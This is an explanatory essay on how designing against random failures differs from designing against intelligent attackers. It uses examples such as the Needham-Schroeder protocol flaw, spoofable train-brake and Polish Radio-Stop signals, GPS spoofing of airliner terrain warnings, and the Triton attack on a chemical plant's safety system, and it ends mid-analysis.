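# Designing against random failures and designing against intelligent adversaries

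## How an accident differs from an attack

Safety engineering aims to keep a system, such as a railway, a chemical plant or an airliner, from harming people and their surroundings. Security engineering addresses many of the same problems but must also deal with malice. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, Ross Anderson (2020) defines it as building systems to remain dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance", and says ordinary engineering skills deal only with error and mischance. In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield instead say that safety protects the environment from the system, while security protects the system from the environment.

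Both professions write emergency procedures in advance. The older industries' procedures look like good models for anyone facing a new danger because they were shaped by long experience of accidents. How well they would work depends largely on whether the new danger behaves like an accident.

The timing and location of a random failure do not depend on what the defender has prepared for. A pump bearing wears out at the same rate whether or not there is a spare pump. An intelligent adversary is a person, group or machine that observes a defence, looks for ways to defeat it and changes its actions accordingly. It does not have to hate the defender. A saboteur who learns about the spare pump will plan to disable both pumps.

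*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example from telecommunications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public formula, and Bob repeats the computation to see whether the two agree. Noise that garbles the message will very rarely also produce the checksum that fits the garbled version, so the checksum works well against noise, and it takes little computation. But Eve, who wants to alter the message on its way, can compute a new checksum for her new text, and it will pass Bob's test. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. This is a form of authentication, which proves that a message comes from someone entitled to send it.

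Whether the secret key is enough depends on what Eve can do. A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. Here Eve knows every formula and can read and change everything on the line, but she does not have the key. If she steals it, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Three barriers

Suppose a plant has three barriers between a fault and a disaster, and each barrier fails once in every 100 demands (occasions on which it has to work). Suppose also that the failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely. An analyst can then multiply the probabilities.

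$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Engineers stack barriers because three mediocre ones that fail independently make one excellent defence. But real barriers have things in common. The same technician may have calibrated all three, or the same flood may reach them. When several components fail together because of one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains a database of such events at commercial reactors, which also covers components with a hidden defect that would have made them fail if they had been needed. Under NRC modelling guidance, components belong in the same group when they are similar in such things as manufacturer, maintenance and environment.

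Say that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. The other nine tenths remain independent. The chance of losing everything on a given demand becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^3 \approx 0.001,$$

or about one in 1,000. The defence is a thousand times weaker than the first calculation promised, and almost all of the risk sits in the first term. Adding barriers does nothing to that term. With ten barriers the independent calculation gives one chance in 10²⁰, a number with no practical meaning, yet if even a hundredth of the failures have a common cause, the true figure is about one in 10,000.

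These failures still happen by chance. An analyst can estimate the one-in-ten figure from maintenance records, and it will probably be about the same next year. An adversary calls for a different kind of calculation. Suppose that defeating the three barriers one by one would cost an attacker $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000. In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier adds up the costs when an attacker must complete several steps, and takes the lowest cost when the attacker has alternatives. Going through all three barriers therefore costs $100,000. But if a thief could get hold of a maintenance laptop that can reconfigure all three for $15,000, an attacker could cause a disaster for that amount. If the owner then spends heavily to make every barrier twice as expensive to defeat, the direct route rises to $200,000, but the attacker can still use the laptop for $15,000.

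An attacker can also exploit random failures. If a barrier fails one time in 100 because it is out of service 1 percent of the time, it is down for about three and a half days a year. Someone who can defeat the other two barriers at will, and can see when the third is down, only has to wait for one of those days. A better estimate of the shared fraction won't correct the one-in-a-million figure, because the attacker can choose to make the three failures coincide. It is still uncertain whether anyone will try and whether the stolen laptop will work, but the product of the three failure rates no longer describes that uncertainty.

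### The average and the maximum

The general form of the contrast is short. Let $d$ stand for the defences somebody has chosen. If chance event $i$ has probability $p_i$ and causes a loss $L_i(d)$, the risk is an average over the events:

$$R_{\text{chance}}(d) = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(d)$$

Against an opponent who can pick any action $a$ from a set $A$, the defender has to look at the maximum:

$$R_{\text{opponent}}(d) = \max_{a \in A} L_a(d)$$

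This maximum is the worst case, the outcome of the adversary's most damaging option. The probabilities in the first formula don't change when the defences do, but in the second formula a change to $d$ may lead the adversary to choose a different $a$. Some of the money spent protecting one place may therefore only move the attack to another.

The best way to spend a limited defense budget depends on whether the threat is chance or an opponent. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves both problems for a defender who divides the budget among several sites, assuming that each unit of money reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. The best plan against chance concentrates the money on the sites where it has the highest impact, while the best plan against an opponent spreads it to lower the damage at whichever site is most vulnerable. Dividing the money in proportion,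 which is common practice, is optimal in neither case.

Suppose an accident or attack would cause damage of 10 at site A, 8 at site B and 6 at site C, and an accident is equally likely at each site. The defender has three units of money to spend. Each unit reduces the damage by 1 point at A or B, or by 2 points at C.

| Plan | Damage at A | Damage at B | Damage at C | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
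| Everything on C | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2.5 on A, 0.5 on B | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |

Site C is the best site to protect if the danger is the weather, but an opponent who knows the plan has a reason to attack site A. The second plan removes that reason. If no opponent ever appears, however, the defender has accepted an average loss of 7 when 6 was possible.

The maximum is also useful only if the set $A$, which the threat model defines, is chosen sensibly. Every defence fails if the opponent can do anything, while leaving out the laptop gives a falsely reassuring answer. The formula further assumes that the opponent knows the defences and wants to cause the most damage as the defender measures it. Real attackers often know less and want something else, such as money.

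### What an emergency playbook takes for granted

Many dangerous systems have a safe state that they enter when something is wrong. For example, a train stops or a plant shuts down. An emergency playbook is a response that people have written in advance, usually to bring about such a state. It has a trigger, a set of actions and a rule for returning to normal. Each part can contain a hidden assumption that is harmless as long as failures are random.

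The trigger relies on the signal meaning what it appears to mean. Designers allow for sensors that break by accident, but somebody who understands the playbook can deliberately raise a false alarm to set off the response, or suppress a true one. Anderson mentions that security companies use cryptography on bank alarm lines so that a robber cannot send an "all's well" signal while he cuts into the safe.

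Engineers who design a system to enter a safe state when it fails assume that the state really is safe and that nobody would want to push the system into it. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that engineers design many rail and power generation systems to stop when they fail, which makes denial-of-service attacks (attacks that prevent a system from working) relatively easy. Stopping can also do more harm than planners expected. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry infected machines at several British hospitals, which reasonably shut down their networks to limit the infection. Anderson notes that the hospitals had standby generators but no standby network. X-ray images now reached the operating theatre through a server in a distant town, so the hospitals had to close their accident and emergency departments.

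The rule for returning to normal operation assumes that the cause of the problem is gone. Replacing the failed part is usually enough after a random failure, and the chance of another failure is then the same as before. After an attack, the attacker may still be present, and has seen how the system was defended. Netkachova and Bloomfield conclude that operators have to plan how to recover and adapt as well as how to stop safely.

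### Satan's computer

The best-known statement of the contrast is *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham. It examines cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers verify each other's identity. Designers often got these protocols wrong, even though a protocol may have only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham attributed this to the network, which belongs to a hostile party, Charlie. He can read, alter, delay and replay the messages that Alice and Bob send each other. Anderson and Needham compared designing for that network to programming a computer that gives wrong answers in the most harmful way at the worst moment. They called this Satan's computer and contrasted it with Murphy's, the ordinary machine on which anything that can go wrong eventually does.

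One of their examples was a protocol that Needham had published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Alice and Bob each have a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can open. Alice sends Bob a random number and her name, encrypted with his key. Bob opens the message and sends back her number with a random number of his own, encrypted with her key. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted with his key. Each has now opened a message that nobody else could open, so each should be sure of the other's identity.

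Gavin Lowe found the flaw in 1995. Suppose Alice starts an ordinary session with Charlie. Charlie decrypts her message, re-encrypts it for Bob, and sends it on. Bob sees Alice's name and replies with her number and his own, encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot decrypt this reply, so he passes it to Alice. She takes it for Charlie's answer, decrypts it, and returns Bob's number encrypted for Charlie, who re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on. Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice, although Charlie has not broken the cipher and Alice and Bob have both followed the protocol. Anderson and Needham compare the attack to playing two grandmasters by post, one as white and one as black, and relaying each one's moves to the other.

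The flaw behind Lowe's attack went unnoticed in three published messages for seventeen years. A comparable flaw in a 1982 protocol by Denning and Sacco lasted twelve. Ordinary use would not have exposed either, because the protocols work when everyone follows the rules. A small change prevents Lowe's attack: adding the names of the parties to the messages. Anderson and Needham generalised this into a principle of explicitness, under which each message should state whom and what it concerns, and designers should write down their goals and starting assumptions.

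"Programming Satan's Computer" concedes that assuming an all-powerful attacker, Charlie, might seem extreme, but defends the assumption with the example of satellite television. Broadcasters cut off customers who had stopped paying by broadcasting a message that made the decoder disable their cards. Pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the message. Later, others used a stolen key to revive cards that had already been disabled. Attacks on these systems cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds. In his 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier took up the image of Satan's computer and added that the adversary keeps trying, "again and again". Random failures involve no such deliberate effort.

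Dusko Pavlovic and Peter-Michael Seidel write in *Security Science (SecSci)* (2025) that all engineering guarantees have the same form, which is that the system will do its job if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. A bridge, for example, will stand if the loads stay below a limit. Security differs, they write, because the environment actively tries to invalidate those assumptions. They describe protocols that expert committees examined for years, agreed were secure, and standardised, but that attackers or other experts then broke. In most cases, the proof of security and the demonstration of insecurity were both logically sound, because the attack used something that the model in the proof had left out.

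Pavlovic and Seidel conclude from this that every security claim has a lifetime, like a scientific theory that has survived its tests so far. The claim that the three barriers are independent may have been true when the analyst wrote it down, but it stops being true when somebody finds the laptop. Pavlovic and Seidel also say that failures in other branches of engineering usually come from engineering errors, while security failures happen despite good practice. This seems too favorable to the other branches, as Kevin Driscoll's work on spacecraft and aircraft electronics shows.

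### Is the difference real?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems, thinks that separating safety from security does more harm than good. She defines safety as freedom from losses, whatever their cause, so an explosion counts as the same loss whether a valve stuck or a saboteur held it open. She therefore thinks analysts should start with the states a system must never enter and design controls to prevent them. In her view, hostile intent adds a few more scenarios near the end of the analysis.

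Leveson's example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran by making them spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter would have protected the machines from Stuxnet, and also from an operator's slip or a programming error. The example is convincing because the limiter's designer doesn't need to consider who might write a worm. Leveson also distrusts safety arguments that rely on the reliability of components, so her approach never depended on the multiplication that fails in the three-barrier example.

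However, if a second software check on the same network as the controller replaced the mechanical limiter, it might work nearly as well against operator slips but provide no protection against the worm. To see this, the analyst needs a threat model that covers what the worm's author can reach. The same issue arises in Leveson's analysis of an aircraft's brakes. Her list of reasons why the automatic brake might not engage includes a wet runway, a faulty wheel-speed sensor and a faulty ground switch. A security analysis adds an adversary who fakes the speed signal or cuts the power to the sensors, and who can deliberately combine several causes that work together. *SAFE and Secure*, a later method of hazard analysis that also handles both problems in one procedure, includes an explicit adversary model. Leveson reports that her combined approach has done better than traditional ones in every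 comparison so far, about a hundred in total. Some caution is in order because she invented the approach. The claim that one analysis can serve both purposes looks sound, but that doesn't mean the analysis can leave the adversary until last.

Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, argues instead that people underrate chance. Safety-critical electronics must typically fail less than once in ten million to one billion hours. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, he estimates that a designer halfway through a career has under 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. If that designer says a failure cannot happen, it means only that he or she has not seen it in those hours.

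On 13 May 2008, a Space Shuttle was loading fuel for mission STS-124 when its four control computers, which compared results in order to outvote a faulty one, began to disagree. First one disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later the remaining three split, and during troubleshooting the last two split as well, so that no computer agreed with any other. All four were working properly. The fault was a cracked diode in a box that sent them messages. The crack made the diode act as a capacitor, which distorted the box's signals, and each receiver read them differently because of small variations in its own threshold. Engineers call a fault that presents different symptoms to different observers a Byzantine fault. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. The puzzle came out of the NASA-funded work on airliner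 computers that Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues describe in *SIFT*, so safety engineers had been modelling broken parts as traitors since the 1970s. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, four computers were enough to survive a fault of this kind, but the shuttle's software for managing them handled it incorrectly.

*The Intertwining of Safety and Security* (Driscoll, 2016), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, concludes from cases like this that at the very low failure rates critical systems require, "Murphy is indistinguishable from Satan, except for coordinated attacks against independent components." Given enough hours, chance can produce the worst that a human attacker could. A system vulnerable to a safety-relevant attack was therefore never as safe as its makers claimed.

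This is a sound warning to designers, and it shows that accidents are not always simple, but it goes too far if taken literally. Random noise has about one chance in 10³⁸ of matching a valid 128-bit authentication code, far below any failure rate that engineers work to, while a thief with the key succeeds every time. Peter Ladkin, whose remark started the same discussion, had also noted that safety functions may work perfectly, without being tampered with, and still not be enough against an intruder. For example, a relief valve large enough for one stuck feed valve may be too small if an intruder opens five at once.

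Driscoll's exception also covers much more than its place at the end of the sentence suggests. When a designer accepts a combination of failures because multiplying their probabilities makes it negligible, the design doesn't protect against a coordinated attack on those independent components. The three barriers depend entirely on this reasoning. On 23 December 2015 intruders cut off 30 substations of Ukraine's regional power companies and left 80,000 customers without electricity. Netkachova and Bloomfield describe how the intruders acted on the grid directly, wrecked the companies' computers with malware, and hit the phone systems with a denial-of-service attack. If these had been unrelated breakdowns, an analyst could reasonably have considered all three on the same day too unlikely to plan for.

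## False emergency signals on trains and in cockpits

The intruders who blacked out part of Ukraine had to attack several systems at once. Triggering the defenders' own emergency procedure can take much less effort, because its designers usually wanted the alarm to be quick and simple to raise. Railways and airlines both depend on such procedures, and both have had false alarms caused by someone's transmitter rather than a fault.

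### A checksum on the brakes

American freight trains used to end in a caboose, a wagon from which crew members watched the rear of the train, but a radio device on the last wagon has replaced it. The device signals to the locomotive whether the rear is moving, about every 40 seconds and immediately after any change, according to Trains' *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*. In an emergency, the driver can also use it to apply the brakes from the back. This helps because the brakes work by a drop in air pressure, which takes time to travel along a pipe as long as the train.

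On 10 July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that an outsider could send the same order with a software-defined radio, in which a computer program generates the signals. The weakness, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727, affects every version of the link. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) explains that the link is vulnerable because it relies on a checksum, the same method that protected Alice's message to Bob from a noisy line but not from Eve.

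Suppose a message consists of the digits 4, 7 and 2, followed by a check digit, which is the last digit of their sum, 3. If interference turns the 7 into a 1, the sum becomes 7, which doesn't match the check digit, so the receiver discards the message. But an attacker who wants the receiver to accept 9, 9, 9 can add the digits to get 27 and send 7 as the check digit.

A real 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so a message that noise has thoroughly scrambled has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of carrying the correct one. If a link scrambled a thousand messages a day, about one would get through every two months. Lengthening the checksum to 160 bits would practically eliminate these errors, but a forger's message would still get through every time.

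A forger who doesn't have the secret key has to guess a message's authentication code. If the code had only 16 bits, each guess would have one chance in 65,536 of being right, and at ten guesses a second he could try every value in under two hours, so engineers use much longer codes. He could also record a genuine brake command and replay it later, since the recording carries a valid code. To prevent this, engineers include a running number in each message so that the receiver can reject any number it has already seen.

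This cryptography already exists, but managing the keys is awkward on a railway. A locomotive works with many different rear devices, some owned by other companies, and each pair would have to establish a shared key before the train leaves. If that step fails in a freight yard, the train either stays there or runs without the protection.

### Twenty years of warnings

Neil Smith, one of the two researchers whom CISA credits, found the weakness in 2012. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* describes what followed, largely from Smith's account. He and a predecessor of CISA spent several years trying to agree on a fix with the Association of American Railroads (AAR), which sets the industry's standards. In 2016 the *Boston Review* published an article based on his findings, and the AAR called it inaccurate. Eric Reuter found the same weakness independently and presented technical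 details at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2018. Smith has since learned that somebody had already reported it to the AAR in 2005. He resubmitted his findings in 2024, and the public warning came a year later.

According to Smith, the AAR wanted the effect proved on a working railway, not only in a laboratory. He found this hard because of what might happen to the train. The demand would have been reasonable for a random failure. If a valve sticks once in a million operations, a large railway will have seen it stick, and a clean record over many years is good evidence that the problem is small. But a clean record is much weaker evidence when the failure happens only if somebody decides to cause it. The same caution applies to CISA's statement that nobody has reported an attack on the link.

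Sources disagree about how hard an attack would be. Smith says that an attacker could do it from a very long distance with equipment costing under $500, and could derail trains or shut down the national railway system. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, and that a widespread attack would be hard without a large presence in the country. However, CISA rates the attack's complexity as low in its own warning.

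The two men seem to be considering different threats. Butera is probably right about scale, since a radio signal has limited range and halting trains across the whole country would take many transmitters. His argument is less reassuring for a town when a single train is carrying chlorine through it. The need for deep knowledge of the protocol is also a weak barrier, because one person who has it can write a program for others who don't. CISA's general advice to keep control equipment off the internet and behind firewalls does not help either, because the device receives its commands by radio.

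The fix is to replace the equipment. In May 2025, the AAR announced a move to a more secure radio standard, starting in 2026, according to CyberInsider. About 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the rear of trains need upgrading. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, wrote that summer that the rollout would not begin until 2027. Smith expects the work to take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion. That is at least $100,000 per device, which seems too high unless he is counting much more than the devices. If his timeline is right, the last of the old equipment will be replaced between 2031 and 2034, at least 26 years after the first report.

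### The signal that stops Polish trains

In August 1980, near Otłoczyn in Poland, a freight train set off without permission onto a line where a passenger train was coming the other way. The dispatchers knew the trains were about to collide but could not stop either one. Sixty-seven people died. The railway responded by introducing the Radio-Stop signal, according to *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023) in the Polish rail magazine Z Biegiem Szyn. The signal has no authentication, so anyone with a railway radio can send it and brake the trains whose radios are working on the same channel.

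Late on Friday 25 August 2023, somebody near Szczecin, in north-west Poland, began repeatedly sending the emergency stop signal. Between signals, railway staff heard the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios. More than 20 train services ran late, according to Notes from Poland (2023), and further false signals followed elsewhere over the weekend. Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) put the total at nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed in at least four regions.

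On the Sunday, false signals stopped several trains in the Podlaskie region, in the north-east. Radio Kielce reported that five trains stopped that morning and were soon moving again. By about one in the afternoon, police had arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, in a flat in Białystok. One was a police officer from a department for technical operations, and the force dismissed him after prosecutors brought charges. According to a summary of a later press report on Ground News, *The Trial over Illegal Train Stops Has Concluded*, the men faced 3.5 and 1.5 years in prison while they awaited the verdict.

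False signals continued after the arrests and had stopped another 25 trains in four regions by one o'clock on the following Tuesday, according to Radio Kraków. The Polish security website Niebezpiecznik had predicted more incidents, reasoning that anyone could send the signals by following public instructions. Some of the later senders may have got the idea from the news. Publicity can introduce an attack to people who would never have thought of it themselves, but it does not make random failures such as worn relays more common.

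Polish officials disagreed about who was responsible. Zbigniew Hoffmann, the secretary of a government committee on national security, had no doubt that Russia was behind the stops. Stanisław Żaryn, a government spokesman on the security services, replied that Russia's interest in destabilising Poland was not enough to attribute the incidents to it. Niebezpiecznik called them pranks. The culprit's identity matters little for the design of the alarm, since a prankster and a foreign service would exploit the same weakness, but it affects how bad the worst case could be.

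False stops had been routine for years. The Polish rail regulator counted 541 in 2018, 709 in 2019, 537 in 2020, 557 in 2021 and 482 in 2022, or about three every two days. It classed them as hooliganism, along with throwing stones at trains. In its report for 2018, it also said that thieves who steal fuel and aggregate (crushed stone and gravel) from freight trains were using the signal to stop them. The thieves only wanted a loaded train to stop, and the signal was the easiest way to do it.

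The longest-running case that the authorities have described ended on 3 April 2025, when police in Wrocław arrested a 57-year-old man as he was trying to stop another train. According to Poland's Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025), he had been halting trains on the city's bridges for more than a year, and the agency worked for months to catch him.

In November 2023, the government ordered PKP PLK, the company that runs the Polish rail network, to solve the problem as fast as possible and report on it every month. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the infrastructure ministry, told parliament in January 2025 that the company was replacing 500 old radio sets with sets that could handle a stop signal that was harder to imitate, and that it planned to start studying such a signal that year. The ministry said the lasting solution was an encoded signal on a new digital radio network. That network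 then covered about 1,600 kilometres of line. A project to equip about 13,800 kilometres was in mediation between the company and its contractor, and the ministry could not name a completion date.

Part of the delay comes from the alarm being shared. As long as some radios can send only the old signal, every train that might meet one of them has to keep responding to it, even if that train already has a better radio. The railway therefore gets little of the benefit until it has replaced nearly all of the old sets. In 2023 Ireneusz Merchel, then head of PKP PLK, put the cost of new radios at about 200 million złoty, most of which the train companies would have to pay. In a further report, Radio Kraków said those companies still had 42 percent of their devices to replace.

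### Terrain warnings

An airliner cannot stop when something is wrong. For one kind of danger its nearest equivalent to a safe state is a steep climb.

For decades, many of the worst airline accidents happened when crews flew working aircraft into hillsides they had not seen. The first warning systems, which airlines fitted in the 1970s, used a radio altimeter. It bounces a radio signal off the ground directly below to measure the aircraft's height, so it cannot detect a cliff ahead. Newer systems also take the aircraft's position, usually from satellite navigation, and look up the terrain along the flight path in a stored database. They sound "terrain" and then "pull up" if the path is about to meet the ground.

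Pilots practise the response to a terrain warning until it is automatic. They disconnect the autopilot, apply full thrust, raise the nose and climb until they are safely above the ground. In daylight, a crew that can see the terrain clearly may judge that there is no danger. At night or in cloud, pilots are trained to climb first and check the warning afterwards, because they may have only seconds. The drill has saved many lives, but it relies on the computer having the aircraft's correct position.

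Satellite-navigation signals are very faint by the time they reach a receiver, and civilian GPS signals carry no authentication. A nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Armed forces do both around war zones, mainly to mislead drones and missiles. When an airliner passes through a spoofed area, its navigation system may calculate that it is at ground level at an airport hundreds of kilometres away. The terrain computer compares this false position with its map and sounds a "pull up" warning, although the aircraft may be ten kilometres above the sea. The navigation system can also keep the false data, so that the warning sounds long after the aircraft has left the area.

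OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and others who work in international flight operations, published a report on spoofing in September 2024. It estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January of that year and about 1,500 a day by August. Only some of these flights received a false terrain warning, but OPSGROUP treated the warnings as one of its main safety concerns because crews who often hear them learn to distrust them.

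The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already warned in a March 2022 bulletin that interference with satellite navigation could cause false terrain warnings with commands to pull up. It told airlines to brief their crews and have them check their position against conventional radio beacons. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave similar advice in January 2024. Crews can also switch off the map-based part of the warning system when they have good reason to think the position it is using is false. They keep the older warnings from the radio altimeter, which need no satellites, but the system can no longer detect a mountain ahead.

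The thieves beside the Polish tracks were targeting trains, but most people who send these signals are not trying to affect airliners. They still choose their signals to deceive a receiver, and an airliner's receiver works on the same principle as a drone's. A safety engineer who treated spoofing as random noise would therefore badly underestimate it, even though nobody is trying to make the aircraft climb.

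Authentication is slowly reaching this field too. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast data that a suitable receiver can verify, but most airliners' receivers cannot use it. Authentication also would not stop every attack, because a receiver works out its position from the exact time at which each signal arrives. An attacker can mislead it by recording genuine signals and sending them again with a slight delay. A running number does not solve this version of the brake command's Monday-and-Tuesday problem, in which the delay is only millionths of a second.

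### How much a warning is worth

Suppose that an aircraft is in real danger of hitting the ground on 1 flight in 100,000, that the system gives a warning in 99 percent of those cases, and that it gives a false warning on 1 in 10,000 of the other flights. These numbers are invented. The chance that a given warning is real follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With $D$ for danger and $W$ for a warning,

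$$P(D \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(W \mid D)\,P(D) + P(W \mid \text{no } D)\,P(\text{no } D)}$$

$$= \frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.0001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.09$$

Even this good system's warnings are correct only about 9 percent of the time, because real danger is so rare. If spoofing raises the false warnings to 1 flight in 50 and nothing else changes, the result is easier to follow by counting flights.

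| In 10 million flights | False warning on 1 in 10,000 | False warning on 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights in real danger | 100 | 100 |
| Real warnings | 99 | 99 |
| False warnings | about 1,000 | about 200,000 |
| Share of warnings that are real | about 9% | about 1 in 2,000 |

The system detects mountains as well as it did before, and a technician testing it on the ground would find nothing wrong. But a warning now carries about 180 times less information about whether the aircraft is in danger.

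The crew should still climb when the warning sounds. Climbing is the better bet if a crash is more than about 2,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, and a crash that kills 150 people surely is. But pilots learn from experience, and one who makes 200 flights a year under the second set of numbers will hear four false warnings a year and a real one about once in 500 years. After a few years of this, a pilot needs unusual discipline to react to the next warning within seconds, with full thrust, as if it were real. Unnecessary climbs also carry a risk, since there may be another aircraft above.

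The figure of 1 in 2,000 is also an average over very different situations, and a crew usually knows which one it is in. Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high, so a crew cruising at 11,000 metres can be certain that a terrain warning is false. On a night approach to an airport between mountains, the danger is much more common than 1 in 100,000, and the crew should obey the same warning immediately. This is the best argument for guidance that tells crews when they may doubt the alarm, rather than asking them always to obey it or leaving the decision to their mood. The guidance works less well when the false data persist after the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, because the false warning may then sound during the kind of approach where the crew ought to obey it.

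### Obeying every alarm, or doubting it

The same weakness harms the two industries in opposite ways. Polish trains always obey the stop signal, so anyone with a transmitter can stop them. Pilots can choose to ignore a warning, and each false one makes them more likely to ignore a real one later. An attacker can exploit this second effect deliberately. If a burglar sets off a house alarm every night for a week, nobody may respond when he breaks in on the eighth night.

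A little algebra helps to weigh them against each other. Let there be $r$ real alarms and $f$ false ones in a year. Obeying a false alarm costs $c$, and ignoring a real one costs $C$. If staff obey a share $q$ of all alarms and cannot tell the two kinds apart, the yearly loss is

$$q f c + (1 - q)\, r\, C.$$

Raising $q$ increases the first term and lowers the second. Because the expression is linear in $q$, the best policy is to obey every alarm if $rC$ is greater than $fc$, and otherwise to obey none.

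Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017 Radio-Stop prevented 58 accidents, while PKP PLK recorded 1,873 unauthorised uses. That is about 32 false signals for every accident prevented. If each false signal delayed five trains by ten minutes, there were about 27 hours of train delay for each accident prevented. Auditors have to judge whether an accident would have happened, but even if they overcounted by a factor of three, having trains obey every signal is well worth the delay.

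This supports the case that Merchel made for his railway in 2023. He said that the system had prevented many dangerous events, and that false signals delayed passenger trains by from under a minute to somewhat over ten minutes but never affected safety. The ABW disagreed about safety when it announced the Wrocław arrest, saying that the man had risked a large-scale disaster by stopping trains on bridges. It did not explain how, but a burning train is harder to escape and harder for rescuers to reach on a bridge. Both had an incentive to take these positions, since Merchel was defending his company's equipment and the agency was announcing a success. No accident from a false stop appears in the Polish accounts, so Merchel's position is more convincing for ordinary stops at ordinary places. But he has not answered the objection that an attacker can now choose where a train stops.

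The algebra has the same gap. It treats $f$ as a given number, like the failure rate of a pump, but people send false signals because trains obey them. If the railway announced that it would ignore Radio-Stop, fuel thieves would stop using it, but the system could no longer prevent another collision like the one at Otłoczyn. The sender also chooses the moment. A ten-minute delay on a quiet Sunday is a nuisance, but a transmitter that keeps sending for hours near a main junction during an evacuation could do much more harm, and the average of 1,873 mostly minor incidents is a poor guide to that harm. Any automatic halt that outsiders can trigger has this problem, including the halts in some emergency plans for AI.

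Defenders of an open signal also have good reason to argue that anybody must be able to raise the alarm in an emergency. A track worker who sees a broken rail should not have to log in, and a system that rejected a genuine signal because a key had expired would put dispatchers back in the position they were in in 1980. But those dispatchers were railway staff, and most people who need to send the signal already have a radio issued by the railway, which can hold the key and add the code automatically. The railway would lose the rare genuine alarm from a stranger with a radio, and any that failed because of a fault in the keys. It would also have to cancel the keys of lost and stolen radios, and its own employees could still send false signals. Z Biegiem Szyn reports that in 2021 the Polish accident investigators counted 706 uses of Radio-Stop and could not identify the sender in 460 of them.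 Railway staff sent the other 246, some of which were also unjustified.

While it waits for better radios, PKP PLK has changed how trains resume after an emergency stop. The train still brakes at once, whoever sent the signal. Merchel explained that the dispatcher and the driver then contact each other to establish whether the alarm really came from their area, and if it did not, the train moves on within minutes. The check therefore happens after the train has braked instead of before, when a mistake or a delay could kill people. This arrangement is sensible and costs almost nothing. But if the two of them talk over the same open radios on which staff heard the Russian anthem, a stranger could also try to give the all-clear, and a false all-clear after a genuine alarm would be far more dangerous than a false stop.

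## The 2017 attack on a chemical plant's safety system

In 2017, intruders at a refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia planted a program in the computers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Researchers call the program Triton or Trisis. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, it was meant to stop those computers from protecting the plant while everything appeared normal.

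### Multiplying the layers

A large chemical plant usually has two separate sets of computers. The ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, a controller that compares their readings with fixed limits, and its own valves and switches. It acts only when a reading crosses a limit, automatically cutting off the fuel or closing a valve to bring the plant to a safe state. Dark Reading reports that the safety system at the Saudi plant monitored burners and sulfur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas.

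Engineers decide how reliable such a system has to be with layer-of-protection analysis. They take one possible accident at a time, estimate how often the event that could start it happens, and multiply by the chance that each protective layer fails when the plant needs it. Suppose a dangerous upset, such as a surge in pressure, happens once in 10 years. Normal control fails to correct it 1 time in 10, and the safety system fails 1 time in 1,000. The accident rate is then

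$$\frac{1}{10\text{ years}} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000\text{ years}}.$$

This is the same multiplication as in the three-barrier example, and people who use the method know that the layers must be independent. They are not supposed to count two layers separately if the layers share a sensor or a valve. But an intruder on the network can defeat two layers that have no equipment in common, and the chance of failure becomes one for each layer he controls.

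| What the intruder controls | Upset | Normal control fails | Safety system fails | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | once in 10 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | once in 100,000 years |
| The safety system | once in 10 years | 1 in 10 | always | once in 100 years |
| The safety system and normal control | once in 10 years | always | always | once in 10 years |
| Both, and he can cause the upset | when he chooses | always | always | when he chooses |

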